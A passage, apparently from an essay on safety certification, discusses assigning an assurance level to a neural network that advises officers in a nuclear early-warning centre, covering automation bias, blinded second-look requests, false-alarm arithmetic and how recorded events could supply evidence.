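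The network's level would then depend on the worst effect its advice could have. If bad advice only wasted a little of the officers' time, assessors might classify the effect as minor and assign level D, much as the FAA's first machine-learning project did for a network that recommends cruising altitudes to a pilot. Engineers also have a more complete method for level D than for any other level. Dmitriev and colleagues add that ARP4754A's system-level objectives treat each component as a black box, so developers can use standard methods to meet them for a learned component.

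Assessors could accept level D only if the network's advice did not in effect decide the outcome. If officers trusted the network so much that they dropped warnings it flagged as doubtful, it would be blocking warnings through them, and it would need the same level as a channel that can block them directly. One safeguard is for the network to request a second look without showing its assessment. The centre could mix these requests with routine ones so that officers did not learn to treat a request as a sign that the warning was false. If display conferences were as frequent as they were around 1980, they would provide plenty of routine events for this.

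The network could usefully reduce the number of false alarms that officers accept. Suppose officers wrongly accept 1 false alarm in 100, the network flags 80% of those for a second look, and the second look corrects half of the flagged errors. The officers would then accept 0.01 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.006, or 0.6%, of false alarms, a reduction of 40%. But the network would sometimes flag a real attack, and each second look would use up part of the few minutes available. The centre could limit the delay by sending the warning on schedule during the second look.

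None of this would lower the level of any other part. The detectors and the voter would have to meet the full requirements as if the network did not exist, just as the ASIL D guard beside a QM controller must in a car. A network in this role would therefore not save a government money on conventional equipment.

The centre could, however, gather evidence by recording the network's output for every event and comparing it with the detectors' outputs and with what turned out to be true. At the 1979–80 rate of conferences that involved no threat, about 3,000 harmless events would occur in 15 months. If the network classified all of them correctly, that would show with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate on such events was below 1 in 1,000. The same records would show how often the network and the detectors were wrong about the same event. They would provide much less evidence about missed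 warnings, because no country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack. That evidence would have to come from test launches, space launches and simulations.
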